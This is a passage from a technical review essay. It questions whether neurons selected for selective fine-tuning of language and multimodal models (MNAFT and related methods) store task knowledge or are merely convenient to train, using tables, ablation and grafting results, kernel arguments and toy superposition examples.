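| None | 44.8 | 28.1 | 63.3 | 46.8 |
| General neurons | 51.8 | 29.1 | 65.9 | 51.7 |
| Specific neurons | 61.7 | 42.7 | 66.5 | 52.8 |
| Both groups (MNAFT) | 75.1 | 54.6 | 75.2 | 60.7 |
| All neurons | 61.6 | 45.8 | 67.2 | 53.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.5 | 51.4 | 65.5 | 50.3 |

On ECOIT, training the specific neurons raised METEOR by 16.9 points, while training the general neurons raised it by 7.0. Li and colleagues conclude that specific neurons capture the finer details that translation requires. On OPUS-MIT-5M, however, the two groups differed by only 0.6 points.

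Neither group alone accounts for MNAFT's result. On ECOIT, the gains from training each group separately add up to 23.9 points, but training both together gained 30.3. On OPUS-MIT-5M, the separate gains add up to 5.8 and the joint gain is 11.9. BLEU shows the same pattern on both tasks. The joint gain would normally be smaller than the sum, because two sets of neurons trained on the same examples learn some of the same things. If the larger joint gain is real, the benefit of changing one group depends on changing the other, for instance because the general neurons have to adapt to new output from the specific ones. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which group has the knowledge.

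A supporter of the view could reply that the two groups hold the task's knowledge together. That fits the numbers, but it is a much weaker claim, because in the layers that MNAFT trains, the two groups include every neuron except those specific to other language pairs and perhaps some unimportant ones.

Excluding those other neurons seems to matter a great deal. Training all neurons gave a METEOR score on ECOIT 13.5 points lower than MNAFT's and no better than training the specific neurons alone. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in irrelevant neurons. However, it is hard to see why retraining neurons specific to Chinese output would make the English translations worse, though it might well ruin the model's Chinese.

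Interference is more plausible when a model learns several tasks at once. Li and colleagues report training times separately for each dataset, which suggests that each copy of the model learned only one dataset. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, had compared joint and separate training in a text-only model. When they trained the model on three tasks together, classification scores peaked with 70% of the neurons trained, and text generation scores peaked with 50%. With separate training, scores kept rising as they trained more neurons.

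The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, could also explain part of the loss. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, found that methods that train few weights need a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does. Li and colleagues don't report their learning rates, so one of the conditions may have had a poorly chosen rate.

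The table also shows a gap between two apparently similar conditions. The all-neurons condition and full fine-tuning both update the vision and language layers, but on ECOIT the first scored 61.6 and the second 68.5. That 6.9-point difference is slightly larger than MNAFT's 6.6-point lead over full fine-tuning. On OPUS-MIT-5M, the all-neurons condition scored higher, at 67.2 against 65.5. Perhaps one condition left out the connector or the attention blocks, but Li and colleagues don't mention any such difference.

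A method similar to MNAFT produced much smaller effects. In *LLaVA-NeuMT*, Wei, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to translate English captions into six languages using the accompanying pictures. They also divided neurons by the variance of their importance scores, and they tested the model on 1,000 items from each of two datasets. When they trained neurons in 40% of the layers, the average BLEU score was 0.1 points higher than with full fine-tuning on one dataset and 0.3 points higher on the other. With 80% of the layers, the gains were 1.0 and 1.7 points.

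The type of neuron also made little difference. The average was 54.1 for a mixture of one specific neuron to nine general ones, 53.7 for specific neurons alone and 53.3 for general neurons alone. (Wei and colleagues rank the last two the other way round in their discussion, which contradicts their table.) Their model receives the English sentence as text and doesn't have to read it from the picture, so these results don't refute those of MNAFT. But they make differences of 10 or 20 points look less typical of the approach.

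### Plots of neuron activity

Li and colleagues also recorded the activations of both types of neurons in the last layer of the image encoder and of the language model. They plotted the results with t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a page and places similar lists close together. In the language model, the activations of specific neurons formed clear clusters for the different translation tasks, while those of general neurons were more mixed. The clusters in the image encoder were less distinct. Li and colleagues call the plots strong evidence of specialisation.

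The clusters in the plots are to be expected, partly because of how the neurons were selected. A neuron counts as specific if its importance score varies across tasks, and its activation is one of the two factors in that score. The selection therefore tends to favour neurons whose activations differ between tasks. A plot of random neurons from the same layer would help to show how large this effect is.

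Li and colleagues also point out that the clusters for German-to-English and French-to-English lie close together, and infer that the neurons capture similarities between languages. But both tasks produce English, and the IIMT versions use the same kind of artificial picture. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also not a reliable guide to similarity.

Even real specialisation would not show where the knowledge is stored. A neuron that is active only on German text might encode that the text is German but nothing about how to translate it.

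### Gaps in the MNAFT experiments

Li and colleagues defend using the test items to score neurons by comparing it to pruning, where engineers use a small sample of data to decide which neurons to remove. The comparison fails because a pruning sample should come from outside the test set. Deciding which weights to train is also part of fitting a model, even if the decision doesn't change them.

Still, the leak is probably too small to explain the results. The scores average over all the tokens of 100 items, so the details of any one sentence have little effect on them. An experiment by Xu and colleagues provides a rough check, although they used a text-only model and a different scoring rule. When they trained the model on new English-to-Chinese examples, neurons selected with an earlier dataset gave a BLEU score of 28.57, and neurons selected with the new examples gave 28.46. If selecting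 neurons on the training examples themselves is no better than selecting them on similar data, selecting them on the test items probably helps little either.

A bigger risk is that Li and colleagues chose the MNAFT settings that scored best on the 100 test items, which would somewhat inflate the method's lead. They had to decide how many layers to train and where to divide general from specific neurons, and they describe no separate validation data for making those decisions.

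The other omissions matter more for the question of storage. Li and colleagues include no matched random control and never switch off the selected neurons to see whether the model needs them. They test the trained models only on translation, although half of their argument for the method is that it protects other abilities.

The MNAFT paper also doesn't report how many neurons were trained, but its memory figures allow a rough guess. Training with MNAFT used 20.8 gigabytes of memory on ECOIT, 8.6 more than LoRA. A standard setup needs about 16 bytes for each trained weight, so the extra 8.6 gigabytes would be enough to train roughly half a billion weights. That would be a substantial part of a 3-billion-parameter model, though some of the extra memory may have been used for other things.

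Supporters of the view that the selected neurons hold the task's knowledge therefore have to rely mainly on evidence from other studies, most of them on text-only models.

### Switching neurons off and training them alone

Leng and Xiong ran both tests on the same neurons, which neither Li and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues did. They used two text-only models, Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1, each with about 7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks and six text generation tasks. For each task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest importance scores, calculated with the same Taylor formula as in MNAFT. The table gives average accuracy for classification and ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, for generation.

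| Condition | Llama-2, classification | Llama-2, generation | Bloom, classification | Bloom, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all tasks | 87.7 | 45.6 | 85.7 | 43.5 |
| Same, random 10% off | 84.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 41.1 |
| Same, task's 10% off | 76.0 | 32.0 | 76.2 | 30.3 |
| Original model | 53.3 | 19.8 | 53.6 | 19.4 |
| Random 10% trained | 54.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 21.0 |
| Task's 10% trained | 83.2 | 37.0 | 81.2 | 34.2 |

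Switching off the neurons selected for a task hurt performance on it far more than switching off random neurons, and training the selected neurons improved performance far more than training random ones. Switching off one task's neurons also hurt that task more than other tasks of the same type. These results fit the view well, because the neurons the model uses for a task are also the ones in which it learns the task most easily.

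But Leng and Xiong switched the neurons off in models they had already fine-tuned on all the tasks, so the damage doesn't show that pretraining had put the knowledge there. Much of the skill also survived. In Llama-2, fine-tuning had raised classification accuracy by 34.4 points, and 22.7 of these remained after they switched off the task's neurons.

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), removing roughly the 10% of neurons that contributed most to a task made a specialised language model fail at it completely, while performance on other tasks remained largely stable. But a task can depend on neurons that don't hold its knowledge. Fine-tuning with LoRA after pruning restored performance, so the network could recover the skill without the removed neurons.

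### Leaving other abilities intact

Gurgurov and colleagues did test what else a model can do after selective fine-tuning. They used the entropy rule described earlier to find neurons specific to each of twelve less common languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. In Llama-3.1-8B, each language had 1,150 to 6,020 such neurons, which made up 0.2% to 0.9% of the model's weights. They trained each language's neurons on up to 100 million tokens of text in that language.

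The average score on tests in the target languages rose from 29.6 to 33.0, while the average on six general benchmarks in English barely changed, from 63.1 to 63.0. LoRA lowered the general average to 56.1, and full fine-tuning lowered it to 25.5. The full fine-tuning result probably reflects this training run more than the method in general, because the model scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, where guessing would score about 25%.

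A random set of the same size is a better comparison, although Gurgurov and colleagues spread it evenly over the layers, while the language neurons are mostly in the upper ones. Training the random set lowered the general average to 58.8 and raised the target-language average only to 29.9. On the four translation tests, however, the average BLEU score rose almost equally, from 18.3 to 22.4 with the language neurons and to 22.1 with the random ones. The gap in the target-language average came from reading comprehension and topic classification, where training random neurons made the model worse. Training the language neurons was therefore safer, but it had hardly any advantage for learning to translate.

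Gurgurov and colleagues also found that, in the later layers, the output weights changed three to five times as much as the input weights. Training seems to have altered what the neurons add to the residual stream more than which inputs activate them. Supporters of the storage view could interpret this as training adding new knowledge about the language to neurons that already respond to it.

Results on programming languages are similar. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), a model fine-tuned for Python with the paper's method solved 46% of problems within three attempts, compared with 42% after LoRA and about 36% before training. It also forgot less than with LoRA. But the method trains whole modules that contain specialised neurons, so these results are not evidence about the neurons by themselves.

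Leng and Xiong had earlier tested forgetting by teaching Llama-2 several tasks in sequence. When they trained only the neurons selected for each new task, average accuracy at the end was 71.3% on a series of four tasks and 70.0% on a series of eight. With full fine-tuning, it was 47.1% and 34.6%. O-LoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles, reached 76.1% and 71.6% without selecting any neurons. Keeping the updates apart evidently protects old skills even when the updates aren't in different neurons.

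It is also unclear which neurons to train so that other abilities are preserved. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) hypothesizes that training a small set of "keystone" neurons will add a skill and preserve the rest. These neurons are active across many tasks, so they resemble MNAFT's general neurons, which did worst on their own.

### The weights that fine-tuning changes

Some researchers infer where a skill is stored from what full fine-tuning changes. In 2024, for example, Xu and colleagues trained only the neurons whose weights full fine-tuning had turned furthest from their original direction. Training 9% of the weights on 20,000 examples of English-to-Chinese translation gave a BLEU score of 28.7, compared with 22.2 for full fine-tuning and 27.2 for LoRA. Adding neurons that had changed little made the results worse.

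However, training only the embedding layer, which holds the token vectors and about 2% of the weights, also beat full fine-tuning on all three language pairs with 20,000 examples. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from changing fewer weights when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues conclude that the selection doesn't need to be very precise.

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, make an explicit claim about storage in multimodal models. Training a language model on pictures with questions and answers improves its visual abilities but damages its language skills. Their hypothesis is that the neurons with the largest changes store the new visual abilities, while small changes spread over many other neurons cause much of the damage. Write θ_base for the language model's weights before this training and Δ for the change in them. An existing remedy, task arithmetic, shrinks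 all the changes by the same factor α:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\Delta$$

Yu and Ananiadou discard or shrink most of the weight changes from fine-tuning, then restore those in the neurons that changed most. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, a Llama 3 model scored 7% when they kept only a fifth of the changes, and 52.6% after they restored the changes in the top 30% of neurons. Restoring the changes in more neurons lowered the visual scores.

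This fits their hypothesis, but 30% is a large share, and the main experiments don't include a comparison with restoring a random 30%. The overall benefit was also tiny. On Llama 3, their best version averaged 62.90 across language and visual abilities, while task arithmetic, which doesn't locate anything, averaged 62.65. On Mistral, the scores were 60.27 and 60.01. If the largest changes contained the visual abilities, one might expect treating them separately to help more.

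The best evidence about where fine-tuning puts a skill comes from a study of much smaller text-only models. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, moved a few weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one, which they call grafting:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{base}}$$

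Here γ is a mask with a one for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a zero for each weight that keeps its original value. They searched for a small mask that lets the grafted model do well on the task. In RoBERTa-base, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01% of the total) recovered most of the accuracy. The average fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on sentence-pair tasks.

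When Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight datasets together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, and a graft for one task helped only that task and a few similar ones. This supports localisation more directly than selective fine-tuning does, because the grafted weights carry the skill, or enough of it to do the task, without further training.

But the masks select single weights, not neurons, and they show where fine-tuning's contribution is, not where the pretrained knowledge it builds on is stored. The search is itself a kind of training, since it looks for any small set of weights that lowers the loss. It could find a sufficient set even if the fine-tuned model also relies on many other changes.

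The result also depends on the training method. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single task with AdamW, a very common training algorithm, they found no small graft that worked well unless they added a penalty on the total change in the weights. So a skill can be concentrated in a few weights after one training run and spread out after another, even if the two models perform about equally well.

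Small grafts made from the weights that had changed most did much worse than those found by the search. This casts doubt on any method that uses the largest changes to locate a new skill, although whole neurons might behave differently from single weights.

Panigrahi and colleagues also found that weights that can learn a task are not necessarily where full fine-tuning stores it. BitFit trains only a network's biases, the constants that its layers add to their results, which make up 0.1% of the weights in RoBERTa. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, it reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for full fine-tuning. But when they grafted only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model, the skill did not transfer, because full fine-tuning had stored it in other weights.

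## The view that the selected neurons are a convenient place to store a change

The BitFit result is consistent with the second view, because the skill went into the biases only when nothing else could change. A gradient mask similarly restricts training to chosen neurons, so any change must be in those neurons. Its location is not evidence of where the model stored related knowledge before training.

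According to this view, the selected neurons are useful because changing them strongly affects the answers, while most of the knowledge the task needs may be in the frozen weights. Its supporters claim only that a set of neurons can work well without holding that knowledge, so they can accept that some sets work better than others.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights and computes

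$$y = (w_1 + w_2)\,x, \qquad w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 0.5$$

The model y = (w₁ + w₂)x, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, has a slope of 1.5, and a new task requires a slope of 3. Training only w₁ raises that weight to 2.5, and training only w₂ raises that weight to 2. Both versions solve the task perfectly. Someone who saw only one of these experiments might conclude that the skill is in whichever weight was trained. If both weights are trained, they have the same gradient, so each rises by 0.75.

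In the original model, w₁ contributes twice as much to the slope as w₂, so it would rank as more important under ablation, yet w₂ can learn the task just as easily. Ablation after training can also mislead, because training can reverse the ranking. If only w₂ was trained, setting it to zero lowers the slope from 3 to 1, while setting w₁ to zero lowers it only to 2.

The two weights are interchangeable only because they multiply the same input. Suppose instead that the model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the picture has German text, x₂ is 1 if its background is white, and each is otherwise 0. If every training picture has German text on white, the two inputs are always equal, and training either weight can still fit the examples. But for German text on a coloured background, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so the model with the trained w₁ gives 2.5 and the model with the trained w₂ gives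 1. If the right answer is still 3, the first model is much closer. The choice of which weight to train can therefore affect how well a model generalises, even if it makes no difference on the training examples.

It can also affect the speed of training. If w₂ reached the output only after multiplication by 0.1, it would have to change ten times as much as w₁ to have the same effect. Its gradient would also be ten times smaller, so at the same learning rate, training would reduce the error about 100 times more slowly. Someone who stopped early might wrongly conclude that the task can't be learned by training w₂.

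### The same argument for a large network

A real network isn't linear in its weights, but for small changes it is approximately so. Write Δf for the changes in the model's outputs on all the training examples, S for the set of trainable weights and Δw_S for the changes in them. Then

$$\Delta f \approx J_S\, \Delta w_S$$

J_S is a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each trainable weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. Now let r be the change in the outputs that would fit the examples. If J_S has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, there is a solution for any r. One of them is

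$$\Delta w_S = J_S^{\top}\,(J_S J_S^{\top})^{-1}\, r$$

Full row rank requires at least as many trainable weights as outputs. If 100,000 translations have 20 tokens each, for example, training has to adjust the probabilities of 2 million correct tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 326 of the language model's almost 400,000 neurons together have that many weights. Having enough weights doesn't guarantee full rank, because neurons that respond alike are largely redundant. But there are so many possible sets of neurons that many of them could plausibly fit the examples, at least approximately.

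The sets can still differ in speed. For squared error, with a suitable scaling of the learning rate α, each step of gradient descent changes the remaining gap to

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - \alpha K_S)\, r, \qquad K_S = J_S J_S^{\top}$$

K_S is the neural tangent kernel of the trainable weights. For each pair of examples, it measures how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. The gap closes quickly in directions where K_S has large eigenvalues and slowly where they are small. Generalisation also depends on K_S, because the change in output on a new example depends on its kernel values with the training examples.

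The kernel for several groups of weights is the sum of their separate kernels. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) show this for layers in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text-only model with 125 million parameters, by applying LoRA to the attention blocks in one, two or three layers. They measured the ratio of the kernel's largest to its smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both. On film reviews, this ratio ranged from about 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The choice of layers never changed accuracy by more than a percentage point on any of the four tasks they tested.

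However, the linear approximation doesn't always hold. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. The kernel consistently performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, but fine-tuning consistently behaved as the theory requires on only eight. The kernel reached 56.0% accuracy at classifying question types from 16 examples per class, while fine-tuning reached 80.3%. MNAFT uses 100,000 examples per task, which may move the weights much further. The argument therefore makes it plausible that many sets of neurons would work, but doesn't prove it.

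### Why high-scoring neurons are easy to train

The Taylor score used in MNAFT is closely related to the gradient. Take a single token, write o for the output of an MLP block, and write q for the gradient of the loss with respect to o. Since o is the sum of the terms h_i v_i, the gradients for a neuron's activation and its output weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = q \cdot v_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = h_i\, q$$

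Multiplying the first by h_i gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\, h_i = h_i\,(q \cdot v_i) = v_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}$$

The left side is the Taylor score before taking the absolute value. The right side is the inner product of the neuron's output weights with their own gradient. An inner product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\lVert v_i \rVert}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\, h_i\right|$$

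Among neurons whose output weights have similar lengths, a high score therefore guarantees a sizeable gradient on that token. The same is true of the input weights u_i in Qwen2.5-VL, because the activation is proportional to u_i and so the inner product of u_i with its gradient is the same number. A rule that picks high-scoring neurons thus tends to pick neurons that can lower the loss quickly.

A neuron can have a low score and still be able to learn quickly. If v_i is (1, 0) and its gradient is (0, 5), the score is zero, although training could quickly change the direction of the neuron's output. The score measures only how much strengthening or weakening the neuron's existing output would help or hurt the model.

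The relationship is also weaker over many tokens, because Li and colleagues average absolute values, while training adds the gradients with their signs. If the inner product is +3 on one token and −3 on another, the score is 3, but the two contributions cancel in training. Parts of the gradient at right angles to v_i may remain, but the score does not measure them.

A large gradient doesn't always mean a large change in the weights, either. Malladi and colleagues point out that early in training, the common optimiser Adam bases its steps on the sign of each gradient and hardly on its size. The weights of high-scoring neurons would then change no more than those of other neurons, but the same amount of change would lower the loss more.

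This link is another possible explanation for two results that seemed to support the storage view. Leng and Xiong found that the neurons whose removal most damaged a task were also good neurons to train. But they selected those neurons with a score that estimates the damage from ablation. The derivation shows that this score also sets a minimum for the gradient, so the selection method guaranteed some agreement between use and trainability.

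In the other result, specific neurons learned one of the MNAFT tasks much better than general neurons did. A specific neuron needs a high score on at least one task, whereas a general one can be like neuron B in the earlier example. Specific neurons would therefore tend to have larger gradients on some task, and might learn faster for that reason alone.

### How few weights are enough

If fine-tuning had to rewrite a large body of knowledge, one would expect it to need many adjustable numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many it needs. They wrote the full list of weights as

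$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads each of these numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension d₉₀ is the smallest d with which training reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

For RoBERTa-large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, they estimated a d₉₀ of 207 on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On QQP, a similar task with about 100 times as many training examples, the estimate was 774. These figures come from a version that uses some of the d numbers to scale the change in each layer. Without the scaling, the MRPC estimate was 322 and the QQP estimate was still 774. The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% is enough to meet the threshold, and guessing between two answers gives about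 50%.

The change in this experiment is small but not local, because each of the 207 numbers changes weights throughout the network. The experiment therefore shows that a task may need few adjustments, but not that they can all be made in a few neurons.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, came closer to testing this by training randomly chosen individual weights and freezing the rest. They used three sizes of OPT, a family of text-only models, on 11 language datasets with 1,000 training examples each. The table gives the average score.

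| Trained weights | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, training one weight in 100,000 lowered the score by less than a point compared with full fine-tuning. Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models tolerate sparser masks, but the number of trained weights may matter more than their share of the model. About 130,000 weights is 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest, and training that many gave a score within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning in all three.

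The random masks worked only with unusually high learning rates. On a sentiment task with Llama-2-7b, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 for a random 0.001% of the weights, 50,000 times higher. The kernel argument explains the direction of this effect. Xu and Zhang prove that, for a linear model, training only a random fraction p of the weights shrinks the relevant eigenvalues to roughly p times their original size. Training then needs larger steps, remains stable with them, and ends further from the starting point. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for every set of weights may therefore make random sets seem unable to learn a task that they are only learning slowly.

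More data also requires more weights, as the rank condition suggests. Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3B on all 27,300 examples of MultiRC, a reading comprehension task. Full fine-tuning scored 81.2%, compared with 80.1% when they trained a random 0.1% of the weights and 72.2% when they trained 0.001%.

These masks covered only the attention blocks, so none of the trained weights belonged to MLP neurons. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroAda*, included other blocks and defined a neuron as one row of any weight matrix. For each neuron in LLaMA-7B, they trained adjustments to a few of its input weights, tuning the learning rate for each experiment. They compared four ways of choosing the weights: largest magnitude, smallest magnitude, largest gradient and random. The choice made little difference. Averaged over different numbers of trained weights, the four methods' accuracy ranged from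 77.7% to 79.2% on common-sense questions and from 35.9% to 36.5% on grade-school mathematics. But performance improved consistently as they allowed more neurons to change, which suggests that spreading the change over more neurons helped more than choosing the right weights.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained the fewest values, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, on grade-school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a reward for correct ones. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable numbers, and to 95% with 120. In a second experiment, with harder training problems, they used another study's score of 88.2% for the untrained model on the same benchmark. Against that baseline, training 13 numbers added only 3.6 points. The average score across six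 mathematics benchmarks rose more, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

Here too, the 13 numbers are not in one place. For each weight matrix W, the method finds its two strongest directions, which are in U, Σ and V, and recombines them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} z_i P_i\right)V^{\top}$$

The P_i are small fixed random matrices, and u is the number of trainable values z_i that each weight matrix uses. The total number of trainable values can be as low as 13 because groups of weight matrices share the same values. The model has 196 of these weight matrices, so about 15 of them share each value on average, and together the 13 values change attention and MLP blocks throughout the network.

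The result also depends on the kind of training. When Morris and colleagues trained the 13 numbers on written solutions instead, accuracy reached only 83%, and such training worked best with at least a million trainable numbers. They suggest that a model imitating a text has to learn many details that don't matter for the answer, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. MNAFT trains the model on written translations, so it probably needs far more than 13 numbers.

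### Sets of weights that do not work

The convenience view would be wrong if it implied that any set of weights would work. Xu and Zhang got lower scores when they trained whole columns of a weight matrix instead of scattered weights, and the scores fell faster as they reduced the number of trained weights. Selecting neurons also means selecting whole rows and columns, so training random neurons may work less well than the good results for scattered weights suggest.

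Training only the most important weights can fail completely. Some language models have "super weights", individual weights critical to how the whole model works. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only these weights always failed, even when up to 36,000 surrounding weights were included, while low-rank changes to whole layers succeeded. By comparison, training a random 0.001% of OPT-1.3B, about 13,000 weights, came within 3.5 points of full fine-tuning, although on different tasks.

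This failure is evidence against the idea that important weights are the best ones to train. It is consistent with the link between scores and gradients, because the Taylor score only estimates importance. In the earlier example with a loss of (h − 2)², removing the neuron did great damage even though the slope at its actual activation was zero. A super weight could similarly be essential but already close to its best value, so changing it would help little.

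A weight's importance can also change during training. *Super-Tuning* (2026), which trains sparse sets of weights for arithmetic, warns that a weight that looks unimportant may become critical once other weights have changed. It therefore doesn't assume that weights with high scores on a measure designed for pruning are always good ones to fine-tune.

### Could a place be convenient because the knowledge is there?

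Supporters of the storage view can reasonably reply that pretraining determines when a neuron is active and what it adds to the residual stream, so a neuron may be easy to train for German because it already encodes something about German. If so, a large gradient is a sign of related knowledge, and the two views are less opposed than they seem.

The experiments with few trainable numbers give this reply some support. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured d₉₀ every 10,000 steps. d₉₀ fell steadily on six tasks, although pretraining never used their datasets. Tasks become easier to learn as the model acquires general knowledge of language. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model may already have had the mathematical knowledge and needed to change only its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable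 numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

But these results indicate only that the knowledge is somewhere in the network. A small change to the selected neurons can make use of knowledge in the frozen weights without containing that knowledge itself.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more specific support. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, even though all of them were free to change. The subset wasn't random, even across different random seeds, data orders and learning algorithms. The pretrained model must therefore have some structure that makes training favour these weights. That structure could be stored knowledge, but the weights could also have large gradients for some other reason.

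Older research on smaller networks suggests that useful knowledge is widely spread. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, looked for subnetworks that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. Each training run produced a different one, even from the same initial weights. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) examines subnetworks of BERT, a pretrained language model. After further training, even those made from the parts that looked least useful scored on average over 15 points higher than a subnetwork of the same size with random initial weights. Pretraining had evidently left something useful in those parts too. If related knowledge is almost everywhere, its presence in the selected neurons can't explain why they are better than others.

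An experimenter could test the two views by comparing the selected neurons with others in the same layers that have equally large gradients on the task, tuning the learning rate separately for each group. If the selected neurons had no advantage, their trainability would be enough to explain why fine-tuning them succeeds. A supporter of the storage view could object that stored knowledge produces the gradients, so matching the groups on gradients also matches them on knowledge.

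A second experiment would avoid this objection by erasing what the selected neurons' output weights store. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter could replace each neuron's output weights v_i with a random vector of the same length, and then train only those weights. Replacing v_i doesn't directly alter the neuron's activation h_i, so the neuron would still respond to the same inputs, and it could still learn because the gradient for v_i is h_i q. If the model learned the task about as well from the same number of examples, the old weights can't have mattered much. If it needed many more examples, they probably did. The experiment would also need a comparison group of neurons for which replacing the output weights does equal damage to the model, because any large disruption makes learning harder.

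The cleanest test would start with knowledge stored in known weights, as *LACUNA* does with facts. The experimenter could then try to change a fact by training either the weights that hold it or other weights with equally large gradients. If both worked equally well, changing the fact would not indicate where the model had stored it.

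## The view that single neurons are the wrong unit, and the reply to it

The storage view and the convenience view both assume that it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron does for a task. Some researchers doubt this, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

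### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the picture contains German text", and the network represents it as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across neurons. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

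$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Suppose there are two neurons and three features, the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, and b is zero.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| German text | 1 | 0 |
| French text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Logo | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A picture with only French text gives activations of −0.5 and 0.87. Multiplying these by the three directions gives −0.5 for German, 1 for French and −0.5 for the logo. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, which leaves only French. The same works for each of the other two features on its own, so two neurons can represent any one of the three features without error.

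The errors occur when features appear together. If a picture has both German and French text, the network recovers each at half strength. If it also has a logo, the three patterns cancel and the network recovers nothing. The errors are more frequent when the features are common. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any feature have more than one. If each occurs independently in half of all pictures, 57% do.

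Elhage and colleagues found that training produces this kind of sharing when it is useful. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually present represented only the two most important. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, despite the resulting interference. A version without ReLU never did this. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks.

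A list of "task neurons" would be misleading in this example. Switching off neuron 1 erases German completely but lowers French and the logo only to 0.75, so ablation would identify neuron 1 as the German neuron. A rule based on how much the size of the activation varies, similar to the variance cut in MNAFT, would classify neuron 1 as general, although it is the only neuron that represents German. Its activation sizes for German, French and the logo are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which vary less than neuron 2's sizes of 0, 0.87 and 0.87.

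Training only one neuron can also change features other than the intended one. Suppose a gradient mask freezes neuron 2 while fine-tuning on German doubles the output weights of neuron 1. The output for German rises from 1 to 2, but the outputs for French and the logo also rise, to 1.25. In a picture with both languages, the output for French falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

A neuron can also respond to several things without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features could have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere, because there are as many neurons as features. Finding such neurons in a real model therefore doesn't prove superposition, but a list of task neurons would be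 equally misleading in either case.

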